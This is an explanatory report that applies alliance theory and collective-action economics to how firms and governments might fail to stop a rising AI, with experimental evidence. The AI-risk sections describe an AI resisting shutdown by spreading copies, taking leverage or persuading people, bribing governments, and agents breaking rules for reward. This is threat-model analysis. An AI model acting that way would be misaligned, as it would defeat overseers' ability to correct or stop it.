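# Buck-passing and chain-ganging among the potential opponents of a dominant actor

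## Threatened actors and the ways they can respond to a dominant one

In international relations, balancing, buck-passing and chain-ganging are ways states respond when one of them grows strong enough to threaten the rest. A state balances when it opposes the rising power by building up its own strength or allying with others. It passes the buck when it leaves the work of stopping that power to another threatened state. Chain-ganging occurs when a state enters a conflict because an ally's defeat or defection would be ruinous to it. The terms come from realism, the school that explains world politics mainly by the distribution of power, and draw most on the work of Kenneth Waltz, the American political scientist whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) became the starting point for much later work on alliances.

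Some writers now consider cases in which the rising power is an AI system pursuing goals that nobody gave it, rather than a state. Both companies and governments could oppose such a system, and each would have to decide whether to take on that burden or hope that somebody else did.

### Anarchy and the expectation of balancing

Anarchy, in this literature, means that no authority stands above states, not that there is disorder. An invaded state has no police to call. It can appeal to the United Nations, but the UN has no army of its own to send against a great power. Each state must therefore look after its own survival, a condition that realists call self-help. Waltz (2000) argues in *Structural Realism After the Cold War* that nuclear weapons changed how some states protect themselves, and perhaps others, but left this condition in place because they put no authority above states.

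Anarchy is constant, but polarity, the number of great powers, varies and affects how states seek safety. Europe was multipolar before each world war, with several great powers, while the Cold War was bipolar, with two. Waltz wrote that when there are more than two great powers, they rely on both their own efforts and alliances. Two superpowers depend almost entirely on their own arms and economies, because losing a small ally hardly changes the balance between them.

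Waltz expected threatened states to balance because the international system is anarchic. *Chain Gangs and Passed Bucks* (Christensen and Snyder, 1990) describes the mechanism he had in mind. The system rewards some behaviour and punishes other kinds, which Waltz called selection. For example, a state that lets a rival grow unchecked may lose territory or independence. Other states learn from this and come to see balancing as prudent, which he called socialization. States also have a reason to join the weaker coalition, because it needs each member's help and must listen to it, whereas the strongest state can dictate to its junior partners.

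Waltz offered this as a theory of outcomes, such as the recurrence of wars and of balances of power, and declined to predict what any one government would do. Another realist, John Mearsheimer, disagrees in *Reckless States and Realism*. He argues that the great powers largely produce these outcomes, so a theory that cannot predict their behaviour will struggle to predict the results. He concludes that Waltz's theory is better at explaining how the world should work than how it has worked. If he is right, balancing is good advice that governments may well ignore, and a coalition may not form even when one is needed.

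Schweller (1994) points out in *Bandwagoning for Profit* that scholars have traditionally thought states balance against threatening increases of power, while practitioners have long expected them to bandwagon, or side with the rising power. John F. Kennedy, for example, warned that if the United States faltered, the whole world would begin to move toward the Communist bloc. Leaders who say such things usually have a commitment to justify, so their words are weak evidence of what other states would do. Still, such warnings show that people who run foreign policy do not take balancing for granted.

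### Four responses

Suppose that a supermarket chain plans to open in a small town and could put every independent food shop there out of business.

The butcher borrows money, refits her shop and stays open later. This is arming, which scholars call internal balancing. She depends on nobody else and pays the full cost herself.

The baker and the greengrocer agree to share a delivery van and the fees of a lawyer who will contest the chain's planning application. They are allying, which is also called external balancing. Each pays less than the butcher, but each now relies on the other to keep paying, and if the greengrocer picks a foolish quarrel with the planning office, the baker may be drawn in.

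A fishmonger who agrees with the other shopkeepers that somebody must stop a retail chain, but leaves them to hire the lawyer, is passing the buck. If they win, he keeps his trade without having spent anything. If the struggle exhausts them, he may even gain their customers. Christensen and Snyder give the same two motives for states, which are to avoid unnecessary costs and to gain relative strength while others fight.

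The cheesemonger bandwagons by selling his lease to the chain and going to work at its cheese counter. He gets a salary, but the chain sets the terms and can later change them.

Neither the fishmonger nor the cheesemonger acts against the supermarket chain, but they want different outcomes. The fishmonger, a buck-passer, would be delighted to see the chain fail, and he might pay for the lawyer if he became sure that nobody else would. The cheesemonger is a bandwagoner, whose income now depends on the chain's success. This difference matters for building a coalition, because a buck-passer may join once he can no longer rely on others, while a bandwagoner has to give up a benefit he already has.

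Inaction can also have more ordinary causes. A shopkeeper may not have heard about the planning application, or may lack the savings to fight it. Political scientists use "underbalancing" for any response to a real threat that is too weak or too late, whatever the cause. Buck-passing is one cause among several, so to show that a state passed the buck, one has to show that it saw the threat and counted on another state to meet it.

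Waltz held that states in a system of several great powers are prone to two opposite errors. They may do too little, each counting on others to stop the rising power, or too much, chaining themselves unconditionally to reckless allies whose survival seems indispensable. Neither error should arise in a system of two, since a superpower does not need small allies to survive and has nobody strong enough to pass the buck to.

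Christensen and Snyder objected that an explanation that can account for any policy and its opposite explains nothing. A government warned against both doing too little and doing too much still does not know which danger it faces. To predict which error to expect, they considered both the number of great powers and whether attackers or defenders were thought to have the advantage.

### A rising AI and a decisive strategic advantage

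A rising AI is an AI system, or many copies of one, gaining power for ends its developers and users did not choose. This definition excludes a government that uses an obedient AI to intimidate its neighbours, which would be an ordinary rising power with a new weapon. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) draws the same distinction. A state that gained a decisive advantage through superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could turn international anarchy into a hierarchy with itself at the top. If the superintelligence escaped human control, it might take the top position instead.

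The usual argument for why a machine would seek power, as Rendall and colleagues note, resembles the realist account of states. A system is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it has more resources and a better chance of surviving, just as a state with almost any ambition does better if it is strong and survives. An AI could harm people without being hostile to them, by consuming resources they need. Its goal might come from faulty training, because developers reward a system for what it does and largely cannot see why it does it.

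It is uncertain whether any of this will happen. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, forty percent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance of power-seeking AI emerging by 2043. Rendall and colleagues also point to present systems that knowingly break rules for a reward, though such rule-breaking is still some way short of a sustained gain in power. Their evidence includes reports on the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's agents at the AI platform Hugging Face.

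The philosopher Nick Bostrom popularised the term "decisive strategic advantage" in *Superintelligence* (2014), meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate everyone else. No coalition, however large, could threaten an actor with such an advantage, so balancing has to succeed before any actor gains one. Analysts disagree about whether AI could provide such a lead. Some worry that it could find and destroy a rival's missile submarines or build a leak-proof missile defence. The political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could defeat such efforts even if a superintelligence directed them, and others expect espionage to erode any lead quickly.

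Those objections concern one state's lead over another. They are less reassuring about a system that has escaped its makers, because Fearon's countermeasures work only if somebody notices the threat and still controls the means to meet it. Rendall and colleagues reject the common belief that people could simply switch off a superintelligence. It would have strong reasons to prevent that, and it could spread copies of itself through the internet, steal information to use as leverage, or persuade people to leave it running. They conclude that the only chance to stop it would come before it became superintelligent.

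If so, opponents could lose their chance well before the AI held a decisive strategic advantage. Lock-in is the point after which opponents can no longer undo the rising actor's advantage. An AI with copies on servers in thirty countries might dominate nobody and yet be beyond the reach of any government acting alone. This inference follows closely from the AI's ability to copy itself, which no rising state has ever had. Opponents would therefore have to take on the burdens of opposition early, when they had the least evidence of a threat.

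### Who could oppose a rising AI, and what it would cost them

A potential balancer is an actor that is threatened by a rising power and could help stop it. If the rising power is an AI, the candidates are the company that developed it, rival laboratories, the firms that supply computing power and chips, the state that hosts the developer, and other states. Rendall and colleagues make arguments about what states would lose through opposition. This report infers companies' losses from what each sells and owns.

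The developer is closest to the system and has the simplest remedies. It can stop a training run, withdraw a model from customers or delete its files. Stopping a run wastes the computing time already used. Withdrawing a model ends its revenue at once, and its customers may sign with a competitor and not come back. AI coding agents already play a crucial part in AI engineering, as Rendall and colleagues observe, so a developer that switches off its best model also slows its own engineers, including those trying to find out what went wrong. The company would be accepting these losses on a suspicion, and if the suspicion proved false, its investors would see only the losses.

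Rival laboratories cannot switch off another developer's model, but they can test it, publish what they find, lend staff and computing power to the defence, and halt work on similar systems of their own. Each of these takes people and machines away from the rival's next product. Halting is the greatest sacrifice, because a laboratory that stops while others continue gives up its place in the market. A rival can also gain by waiting, because if the developer withdraws its model, its customers will need a new supplier and the rival is the obvious choice. The fishmonger is in a similar position, except that he profits from his neighbours' exhaustion rather than from someone doing the right thing.

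Cloud companies own the data centres on which AI systems run, and chip companies make the processors inside them. A cloud company can close an account or shut down a data centre. It would lose the fees of what may be one of its largest customers, risk a lawsuit for breach of contract, and perhaps interrupt hospitals and banks whose programs run in the same place. A chip maker can refuse to deliver, but it would lose the sale, and the refusal would work slowly because it doesn't affect processors already installed. Neither kind of company can stop an AI system alone once copies are running on a competitor's machines, so each could bear these losses and achieve nothing.

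Unlike any company, the host state can order the developer, the cloud companies and every laboratory on its territory to stop, and send police if they refuse. Doing so would risk court battles, lost tax revenue and the anger of an industry on which its economy may depend. The state would also fear falling behind another country, a fear that is strong in the United States. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire artificial general intelligence (AI that matches the most competent people at most mental tasks). President Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" A government that believes this will think that shutting down its leading laboratory helps China, whatever the laboratory's model has been doing.

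Other states face the greatest risks in responding. They can protest, impose sanctions, launch cyberattacks on the AI system or, at the extreme, bomb the data centres that house it. Rendall and colleagues doubt that cyberattacks would be enough. The leading AI countries, the United States and China, both have nuclear weapons, so an air strike on either one's data centres would risk nuclear war. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine either country going to war to prevent a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They add that a government might accept the risk if it saw a rival about to gain a decisive strategic advantage, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Their argument concerns a race between states and applies only partly to an escaped AI on foreign soil, because the host state would also be under threat and might welcome help,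 or might refuse to believe that it needed any.

These actors can also bandwagon. Rendall and colleagues quote a scenario in which an AI sends copies of its source code to foreign governments that have little to lose and promises to help them dominate the world. A weak state with a grievance might accept. A company could bandwagon simply by continuing to sell a profitable system and choosing not to ask what the system was doing.

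Actors further removed from the AI tend to have more to lose by opposing it. A developer that acts early loses money, while a foreign government that acts late may have to risk its cities. Everyone would lose least if the developer acted, but the developer also has the most revenue that depends on the belief that nothing is wrong.

### A theory built for states

Waltz assumed, as Mearsheimer recalls, that states are the key actors in international politics and that they operate under anarchy. Laboratories and chip makers, by contrast, operate under governments that can tax them, enforce their contracts and order them to share the cost of a common defence. Two American companies are therefore less free to pass the buck to each other than France and Britain were in the 1930s. A Chinese laboratory and an American one have no common government, so the theory's conditions hold better between them.

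The analogy with states fits AI less well than it fits AI's potential opponents. A rising state has borders and an army that its neighbours can count, and that army takes years to build. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues say, and assessments of its abilities are often wrong. The opponents of a widely used AI might also run their ministries and factories on its labour, which the neighbours of a rising state do not usually do.

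Rendall and colleagues already borrow from the theory when they describe a possible security dilemma between people and machines, in which humans fear that AI will gain the upper hand, AI expects that they may shut it down, and each side has an incentive to strike first. Waltz designed the theory for states, not companies or AI. Any prediction about which governments and companies would oppose a rising AI, and which would leave the task to others, is therefore an inference from alliance theory. Its strength depends on whether the mechanisms that explain how states behave also operate among companies, and against an opponent that can copy itself.

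## Why each threatened actor waits for another to act

Economists have derived buck-passing from what each actor gains and loses by acting, without assuming that the actors are states. Their results therefore apply equally to shopkeepers, AI laboratories, and countries such as France and Britain. Economists have also worked out how long a group of threatened actors is likely to wait, and whether a larger group waits longer.

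### The defeat of a threat as a collective good

A collective good is a benefit that reaches those who did not pay for it. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) classify a good as collective if nobody can feasibly keep non-payers from enjoying it, or if extending it to one more member of the group costs little or nothing. The defeat of a common enemy usually meets both conditions. If the shopkeepers' lawyer keeps the supermarket out of town, the fishmonger's shop survives along with the others, and saving it adds nothing to the lawyer's bill.

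A self-interested actor weighs the full burden of its effort against only its own share of the benefit, so it contributes too little, even though it badly wants the threat gone. Olson and Zeckhauser proposed this to counter a popular explanation from the 1960s that Americans paid a large share of NATO's costs because they were morally better than their allies.

The argument applies even without a treaty. States that share a danger have a reason to treat each other as allies, because the fall of one would strengthen the enemy against the rest. A large ally gains little by threatening to abandon a small one, because carrying out the threat would hurt the large ally too. By inference, the potential balancers of a rising AI already form a kind of alliance, and a government with excellent cyber defences could hardly make others contribute more by threatening to let the AI win.

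### Two allies and the unit that nobody buys

Suppose two allies face the same enemy. Total effort, G, is the sum of what each supplies. An ally gains v × ln(G) from that total, where v is how much it has at stake, and loses 1 for each unit it supplies itself. Because the natural logarithm, ln, rises ever more slowly, each further unit of effort is worth less than the one before. At a total of G, a little more effort is worth v/G per unit to the ally, so it adds effort while v/G is above 1 and stops when G equals v.

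Let v be 3 for the larger ally and 1 for the smaller, so that the larger wants 3 units in total and the smaller wants 1. Once the larger has supplied its 3 units, a little more effort is worth only a third of its price to the smaller ally, which therefore supplies nothing. The larger cannot change this by cutting back to 2 units, because the smaller still wants only 1. Olson and Zeckhauser reach the same result with two imaginary countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it would have bought alone, and Little Atlantis buys none.

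The allies have a combined stake of 4, and the best total for the pair is 4 units. The fourth unit would cost 1 and bring the larger ally 0.86 and the smaller 0.29, or 1.15 between them. Neither ally would gain enough to pay for it alone, so they stop at 3 units. If they split the cost of the fourth unit three to one, at 0.75 and 0.25, both would come out ahead. Olson and Zeckhauser make the general point that allies reach the best total only if they share the cost of additional effort in the same proportions as its benefits. In practice, each ally would have to admit how much it benefits, which it does not want to do.

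It is harder to persuade the smaller ally to accept a three-to-one split of the whole defence. It now gets protection worth 1.1 without contributing, and would be left with 0.39 if it supplied one unit of a four-unit defence. Olson (2008), in *collective action*, an entry in a dictionary of economics, called this pattern the "exploitation of the great by the small". Adding more small allies doesn't help either. With ten of them, each with a v of 1, the best total would be 13 units, but the large ally would still supply 3 on its own.

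Olson and Zeckhauser tested the idea on fourteen NATO members in 1964. If it was right, countries with larger economies should have spent larger shares of their income on defence. The rank correlation between the two was 0.49, where 0 means no relation and 1 means an identical order. A correlation this strong would arise by chance less than one time in twenty. The United States spent 9.0 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. With so few countries, one exception can change the result considerably. Portugal had the second-smallest economy but the second-highest defence share, and recalculating from their figures without it gives a correlation of about 0.73.

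Portugal was then fighting an independence movement in Angola, a war unrelated to NATO. Olson and Zeckhauser use this example to illustrate a qualification to their theory: forces that also serve a country's private purposes add to the common defence, so the shortfall shrinks. An alliance whose members distrust one another may even end up with larger forces than a friendly one, because each member arms partly against the rest. The equivalent for AI, again by inference, would be a laboratory that guards its models closely to protect trade secrets and thereby makes it harder for an AI to copy itself out.

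All-out war is a second exception. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 even as American mobilisation gave it more and more allied strength. When danger is that extreme, allies stop cutting back as others do more, and the largest no longer bears a disproportionate share of the burden. But Olson and Zeckhauser found that total defence still falls short as long as members would value more of it. This exception also offers little reassurance about a rising AI, because the AI's opponents would have to act early, before the danger became that extreme.

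### The volunteer's dilemma

Shopkeepers can spend a little more or a little less on a lawyer, but other acts are all or nothing. For example, one call reporting a broken traffic signal is as good as fifty. The sociologist Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of case as a game in *Volunteer's Dilemma*.

N actors each choose whether to act, without seeing the others' choices. If at least one acts, all of them gain B. Each one that acts loses C, which is less than B. If nobody acts, nobody gains anything. An actor therefore does best to act if all the others abstain, and to abstain if any of them acts.

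If the actors are alike and cannot talk, nothing marks out one of them for the job, so the natural solution is one in which all follow the same rule. That rule has to include some chance. If all were sure to act, each would do better by abstaining, and if all were sure to abstain, each would do better by acting. Let q be the probability that any one actor abstains. Acting brings B − C for certain. Abstaining brings B unless the other N − 1 actors all abstain too, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so on average it is worth B × (1 − q^(N−1)). Actors will leave the choice to chance only if the two options are equally good, and that requires

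q^(N−1) = C/B, or q = (C/B)^(1/(N−1)).

The probability that all N abstain is then

q^N = (C/B)^(N/(N−1)).

Suppose that acting costs each actor a fifth of what the result is worth to it. With two actors, each abstains 20 per cent of the time, and both do so 4 per cent of the time. With five, each abstains 67 per cent of the time, and nobody acts in 13 per cent of cases. With twenty, the figures are 92 and 18 per cent. The chance that nobody acts keeps rising with the size of the group but never exceeds the ratio of cost to benefit (C/B), here 20 per cent. The average number of volunteers stays at about 1.6 or 1.7, so sometimes two or three actors volunteer when one would be enough, and sometimes nobody does.

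Acting and abstaining are equally good in equilibrium, so no actor gains on average by sometimes leaving the task to others. Each expects B − C, the same as if it volunteered every time. Diekmann connected the game to diffusion of responsibility, the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané's term for bystanders' tendency to leave an emergency to one another.

The chance that nobody acts cannot exceed C/B, so in this model inaction should be less of a problem when the threat is catastrophic than when it is minor. If the loss at stake is a hundred times the cost of acting, twenty actors all abstain less than 1 per cent of the time. This is a serious objection to applying the game to AI, but it holds only if actors know that the threat is real. If they think there is a one in twenty chance that the AI is dangerous, the expected benefit of acting falls to five times the cost. The ratio of cost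 to expected benefit is then back at 0.2 and the chance that nobody acts at 18 per cent, even when the AI turns out to be dangerous.

Another objection is that some people like to be the one who helps. Bergstrom, Garratt and Leo (2017), in *Let Me, or Let George?*, point out that Wikipedia and blood banks depend on enormous numbers of unpaid volunteers, which should be impossible if everyone thought as Diekmann's actors do. In their experiment, between 15 and 36 per cent of subjects acted as if they would rather pay a small sum to help someone than see another person do it. If 15 per cent of potential balancers felt like this, a group of twenty would include at least one of them 96 per cent of the time. However, the sums were one and four dollars, and fewer people were eager to pay four. A company that enjoys being thought responsible may publish a warning about a rival's system, but it is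 less likely to enjoy switching off its own. Most buck-passers probably resemble what Bergstrom and colleagues call last-resort types, who will act if nobody else does but would much prefer that somebody else did.

### How long a group waits

In Diekmann's model, each actor decides only once, but real actors can usually wait to see whether another acts first. Suppose that each of N actors loses d per month until one of them ends the problem, and that the one who does so loses C. An actor that waits loses d for each month of waiting, but it avoids losing C if another acts in the meantime.

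In the equilibrium where all behave alike, these must balance. Let each actor move with a probability of λ per month, as long as nobody else has. The chance per month that one of the others moves is (N − 1)λ, and each such move saves the waiting actor C. Setting (N − 1)λC equal to d gives λ = d/((N − 1)C). The group as a whole then moves at the rate of Nλ per month, so the expected delay is

(N − 1)C/(Nd).

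When C equals twelve months of loss, two actors wait six months on average and ten wait 10.8. With more actors, each is less likely to act in a given month, and their larger number does not fully make up for this. The average delay never passes twelve months, but each actor expects to lose the equivalent of C, as much as if it had solved the problem alone on the first day. Ten actors together therefore expect to lose ten times C.

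The risk of lock-in makes waiting more dangerous, but it leads actors to move sooner only if they believe in it. The following figures are an inference from the waiting game, not a finding about AI. They assume that the ten actors above also face a 2 per cent chance each month of a lock-in that would harm each of them as much as ten years of the present losses. If the actors know this, each month of waiting is about three times as harmful to them as before, the expected delay falls from 10.8 months to 3.4, and the chance that lock-in comes before anybody acts is about 6 per cent. If they don't know it, they wait as long as before, and that chance is about 18 per cent.

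Like the volunteer's dilemma, this game also has equilibria with no delay. *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* (Bilodeau and Slivinski, 1994) proves that for each actor there is an equilibrium in which that actor moves at once and the others never do. For example, if everyone is certain that the developer will shut its model down, nobody else has to act, and if the developer is certain that nobody else ever will, it does best to act immediately. The delay therefore comes from not knowing who is supposed to act, and an agreement that settles this could end the delay without changing what anyone loses by acting or waiting.

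Bilodeau and Slivinski then ask which of these equilibria is most likely, and find a definite answer when the actors have only a limited time in which to benefit. Suppose that a nuisance will go away by itself after 24 months. Ending it sooner costs a developer the equivalent of six months of its losses, a rival laboratory twelve months and a ministry eighteen. The ministry will not act after month 6, when fewer than eighteen months of relief remain, and the rival will not act after month 12. From then on only the developer might still act, so it does so at once. Shortly before month 12, therefore, the rival prefers to wait for the developer, and the developer foresees this and acts then too. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point, so the developer acts on the first day while the others wait. In general, other things being equal, the volunteer is the actor with the largest benefit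 relative to the cost, the most impatient actor, or the one with the longest time to enjoy the result.

The argument that reasons backwards from the last remaining volunteer would probably not apply to a rising AI. It requires each actor to know what the others would lose by acting, but a company's losses from withdrawing a model are a commercial secret. It also assumes that acting eventually stops being worthwhile, so that potential balancers drop out until one remains. But acting is worth more than ever on the last day before lock-in, so none of them would drop out.

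### Unequal costs and larger groups

In the game above, a larger group waits longer. Bliss and Nalebuff (1984) reached nearly the opposite result in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing* by changing one assumption. Their actors value the solution equally but have different costs of supplying it, and each knows only its own cost. They prove that there is an equilibrium in which actors with higher costs wait longer, so the actor with the lowest cost acts first. The delay is wasteful, but it selects that actor without anyone having to reveal a cost. As the group grows without limit, the actor with the lowest cost acts almost at once and the waste disappears.

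In a simple version of the waiting game, where costs are private and nobody discounts the future, the expected delay is still (N − 1)C/(Nd), but C is now the expected lowest cost among the N actors. A larger group is more likely to include an actor with a low cost. The table compares the three cases. In the first results column, acting costs a fifth of the benefit. In the second, acting costs every actor twelve months of loss. In the third, costs are private and range from zero to 24 months of loss, with the same average of twelve.

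| Number of actors | Chance that nobody acts, with one chance to act | Expected delay, equal costs | Expected delay, private unequal costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 6.0 months | 4.0 months |
| 5 | 13% | 9.6 months | 3.2 months |
| 10 | 17% | 10.8 months | 2.0 months |
| 20 | 18% | 11.4 months | 1.1 months |

Whether more potential balancers help or hinder therefore depends on how much they differ in what they would lose by acting, and in particular on whether some would lose very little. If every actor would lose at least as much by acting as by waiting six months, the delay in a very large group would approach six months. Few actors could stop a rising AI, and among them the developer, the cloud company and the host state would all lose a good deal by acting. Adding many small actors with nothing to lose would shorten the wait only if one of them could stop the AI.

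Bliss and Nalebuff's result also describes only one of many equilibria. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) showed that a waiting game with private information generally has a continuum of equilibria in which the contestants behave differently. A visible difference between contestants can be enough to sustain these equilibria, even if it doesn't affect costs or benefits. For example, everyone might expect a company to deal with the system simply because that company built it, however costly that was. Barbieri, Konrad and Malueg (2019), in *Preemption Contests Between Groups*, studied a related case in which several groups compete to act first. A member with a given cost is more reluctant to move in a larger group, but the contest may still end sooner because more members might have low costs.

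### Which acts against a rising AI invite waiting

Whether one volunteer is enough depends on how the efforts of different actors combine. The economist Jack Hirshleifer sorted collective goods this way in 1983. In a summation good the efforts add up, as the allies' units of defence did above. In a best-shot good only the largest effort counts. *From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer 1985) describes the amount of a weakest-link good available to everyone as the minimum of what each contributes. For example, an island protected by a ring of dykes, each maintained by a different landowner, is as safe as its lowest dyke.

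Hirshleifer concluded that self-interested actors undersupply best-shot goods more, and weakest-link goods less, than goods for which everyone's efforts add up. Later experiments in Harrison and Hirshleifer's *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (1989) supported this. Only the best effort counts toward a best-shot good, so anyone who expects another to do the job has no reason to contribute. A weakest-link good depends on the smallest contribution, so nobody can leave the job to others, who could not make up for what is missing. Hirshleifer thought this helped to explain why people are so unselfish after disasters, when a community's survival may depend on each person doing his duty.

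*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists coordination failures among the factors that make every kind of AI risk more likely and more severe, even when everyone agrees on the problem. Hirshleifer's categories suggest that these failures would take different forms depending on what a rising AI's opponents were trying to do. The rest of this argument is inference from his theory.

While the AI runs only on machines that its developer rents or owns, shutting it down is a best-shot good, meaning that one act is enough and further acts add nothing. The developer could do it, but so could the cloud company that owns the machines, and the host state could order either of them to. The developer's managers may prefer to wait for an order so that they don't have to explain the decision to investors. Managers at the cloud company may assume that the developer knows its own system best,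 while officials may take the silence of both companies as a sign that nothing is wrong. If only the developer could stop the AI, it would have nobody to wait for, and it would act whenever it stood to gain more than it would lose. This doesn't justify leaving the decision to the developer, since it might not stand to gain more than it would lose. But giving more actors the power to shut a system down also gives each of them more people to wait for, unless they have agreed on who goes first.

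Pooled defence, meaning a joint effort to patch software, watch networks and hunt down copies of an AI that has already spread, is mostly a summation good, because every engineer adds to the total and none is indispensable. Olson and Zeckhauser's result applies directly, so the actors with the most at stake would contribute most of the effort, and those with less would contribute little or nothing. Zeckhauser (2015) explained that a player twice as big gains twice as much from each unit of the common good, other things being equal. Some parts of the work would be closer to best-shot goods. If one laboratory finds a reliable way to detect hidden copies, all the others can use it, so each has a reason to let another laboratory do the research.

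Refusing to host the AI's copies is a weakest-link good, because an AI that can run anywhere needs only one willing or careless host. If thirty hosts each had an independent 95 per cent chance of keeping it out, the chance that all of them succeeded would be about 21 per cent. No host could pass the buck, because another's refusal would not replace its own. But a host might still not refuse, because its refusal achieves nothing if another host accepts the AI. Barbieri and Malueg, in *Voluntary Provision of Public Goods with Private Information*, found that when costs are private, weakest-link goods have several equilibria, and even the best of them is inefficient.

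Less than unanimity might be enough, for instance if the remaining hosts had too few machines to be useful to the AI. *Dynamic Collective Action and the Power of Large Numbers* (Battaglini and Palfrey, 2024) studies groups that need a minimum number of participants and whose members have private costs. Members of such groups also have an incentive to delay, because they want to see who else commits first. Pledges that take effect only once enough others have signed could help with that kind of delay. They would be of little use before the AI has spread, when one actor's action is enough and each would be happy to see another sign alone.

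An AI that copies itself therefore turns a best-shot problem into a weakest-link one. Its opponents need the cooperation of hosts they have never dealt with, some of which may be earning money from the AI.

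## Experiments on groups that face a shared threat

The models of waiting assume that people calculate their own interests exactly. Economists have tested this by paying people to play the games in these models, and found that one of the most pessimistic predictions was wrong.

### Do larger groups fail more often?

Diekmann's volunteer's dilemma predicts that the chance that nobody acts rises with group size. Goeree, Holt and Smith tested this in *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (2017) with groups of 2, 3, 6, 9 and 12 people over twenty rounds. Each player received 1 if anybody volunteered and 0.2 if nobody did. Volunteering cost 0.2, a quarter of the 0.8 that each player gained from having a volunteer.

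Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts. But larger groups were less likely to end up without a volunteer, contrary to the theory. Goeree and colleagues explain this by adding "noise" to the theory, meaning that people usually pick the option that pays better but sometimes pick the other, especially when the two are worth nearly the same. In a group of twelve, the original theory predicts that each person volunteers only 12 per cent of the time, so most departures from it add volunteers, and the group needs only one.

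The table compares the two theories. The noisy theory's volunteering rates come from *Application: Quantal Response Equilibrium and the Volunteer's Dilemma*, a later re-analysis that fitted the theory to the players' choices. The other figures are calculated from the payoffs and these rates.

| Group size | Each volunteers, exact theory | Each volunteers, with noise | Nobody volunteers, exact theory | Nobody volunteers, with noise |
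|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 67% | 6% | 11% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 13% | 13% |
| 6 | 24% | 31% | 19% | 11% |
| 9 | 16% | 24% | 21% | 9% |
| 12 | 12% | 20% | 22% | 7% |

Kopányi-Peuker (2018), in *Yes, I'll do it*, tested much larger groups. In Amsterdam and Valencia, 648 people each decided once whether to volunteer, in groups of 3, 15, 39 or about 100. Everyone in a group earned €10 if at least one person volunteered, and volunteering cost €5 in some groups and €8 in others. In groups of 15, the theory predicts that 5 per cent of people will volunteer at the lower cost and under 2 per cent at the higher, but 20 and 11 per cent did. All sixteen groups of 15 or more had at least one volunteer, whereas the theory predicts that about six would.

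Groups of three, the smallest, did worst. A third of them had no volunteer when volunteering cost €5, and 59 per cent had none when it cost €8. People who did not volunteer mostly agreed with the statement that they had expected others to do so, which is how buck-passers reason.

Darley and Latané found in 1968 that people were less likely to report a stranger's seizure when more bystanders were present. However, as Kopányi-Peuker points out, each group in their experiment contained only one real subject, and the rest were the experimenters' assistants. The experiment therefore shows that each bystander is less likely to help in a larger group, but not that the victim is less likely to get help, so it need not contradict the good results for large groups.

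Whether this is reassuring about a rising AI depends on how many actors could stop it. Only a few could shut the system down while it runs on its developer's machines, so the groups of three are the closest comparison. Some of the extra volunteers in a crowd also act on a whim, and a company that needs its board and lawyers to agree is unlikely to withdraw its best product that way. The results for large groups apply better to warnings, because several hundred employees might know that a system has misbehaved and one can be enough to warn the public.

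### Reaching a target together

Hunting down an AI that has already spread would take more than one volunteer. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues (2008) designed a game for this kind of problem in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. Six students each received €40 and could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account in each of ten rounds. If the account reached €120, the students kept whatever money they had left. If it fell short, they lost all of that money with a probability of 90 per cent in some groups, 50 per cent in others and 10 per cent in the rest.

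When the risk was 90 per cent, five of ten groups reached the target and the others narrowly missed it. One of ten reached it when the risk was 50 per cent, and none did when it was 10 per cent.

If every student paid an equal share of the target, €20, each was certain to keep €20. If nobody paid, each would keep an average of €4 at a 90 per cent risk of losing their money, €20 at a 50 per cent risk and €36 at a 10 per cent risk. The groups facing a 10 per cent risk were therefore right not to meet the target, and those facing 50 per cent had little to gain by meeting it. Only the groups facing a 90 per cent risk had a clear reason to pay, and half of them still missed the target.

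A government that thinks a dangerous AI unlikely could reason like the students who faced a 10 per cent risk. But the students could lose only twice what they had to pay, whereas a government might lose far more than it would spend on a defence. At a 10 per cent risk, the defence would be worth buying if the loss were more than ten times its cost.

Talking may help such groups. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a similar game in which players did better when they could share their feelings and expectations, even if they came from different cultures. Committed free riders ignored these messages. The benefit came from cooperative players, who kept contributing for longer when the group fell behind.

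### When nobody knows where the threshold lies

Milinski's students knew exactly how much they had to collect. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, studied what happens when players do not know that amount, or how much they could lose. They put 400 students in Magdeburg, Germany, into groups of ten.

Each student could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold, every member lost €15. In the simplest version the threshold was 150 chips. In other versions, a spinning wheel set the loss (between €10 and €20), the threshold (between 100 and 200 chips), or both after the students had bought their chips. Before buying, each student proposed a total for the group and pledged a contribution, neither of which was binding.

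| What was uncertain | Average proposed total | Average pledged total | Average chips bought | Groups that escaped the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 152 | 147 | 151 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the loss | 149 | 144 | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| Threshold | 166 | 158 | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 167 | 155 | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Uncertainty about the loss made no significant difference to contributions, while uncertainty about the threshold halved them. Students who did not know the threshold also proposed and pledged more than the others, but about four in five of them contributed less than they had pledged. Among students who knew the threshold, 98 per cent contributed at least what they had pledged, and the two groups that missed it did so because one member in each contributed far less than promised.

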